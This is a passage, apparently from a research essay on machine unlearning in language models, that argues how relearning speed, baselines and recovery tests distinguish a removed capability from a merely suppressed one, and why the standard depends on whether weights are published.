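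High savings against a proper baseline show that the removal was incomplete, but what survived may be much less than the capability. The geometry of the weights can make relearning easier even when no working mechanism is left, and a changed preference for certain words can speed up training on its own. Concluding that the capability was there all along requires evidence of suppression, such as a fact that returns after training on unrelated material or after researchers disable the neurons that suppress it.

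Slow recovery doesn't prove that an ability was completely removed, either. Training on other facts about the same authors didn't bring back the names in TOFU, and a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that they were erased. A failure to recover is evidence only about the kinds and amounts of training that researchers tried.

A capability should be called "removed" only if the model relearns it no faster than a baseline never trained on it, across several kinds of data, and "suppressed" if tests show that its mechanism survived. If nobody has run these tests, it is safer to say that the model lost the capability on a particular set of questions. Which standard a developer needs depends on who can retrain the model. Suppression may be enough for a company that keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, but not for one that publishes them.

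A capability can be optional even if its removal doesn't meet this standard. If a model stops speaking Korean and its English stays the same, its English doesn't depend on the ability to produce Korean, even if that ability would return within a hundred training steps. But the suppressed mechanism may still support other capabilities, as might have happened in the Exclusive Unlearning models.

Fresh students provide the stronger evidence. If a student adds and subtracts well but learns to multiply as slowly as a network that has never seen multiplication, it can't be relying on a hidden multiplication mechanism to add and subtract.
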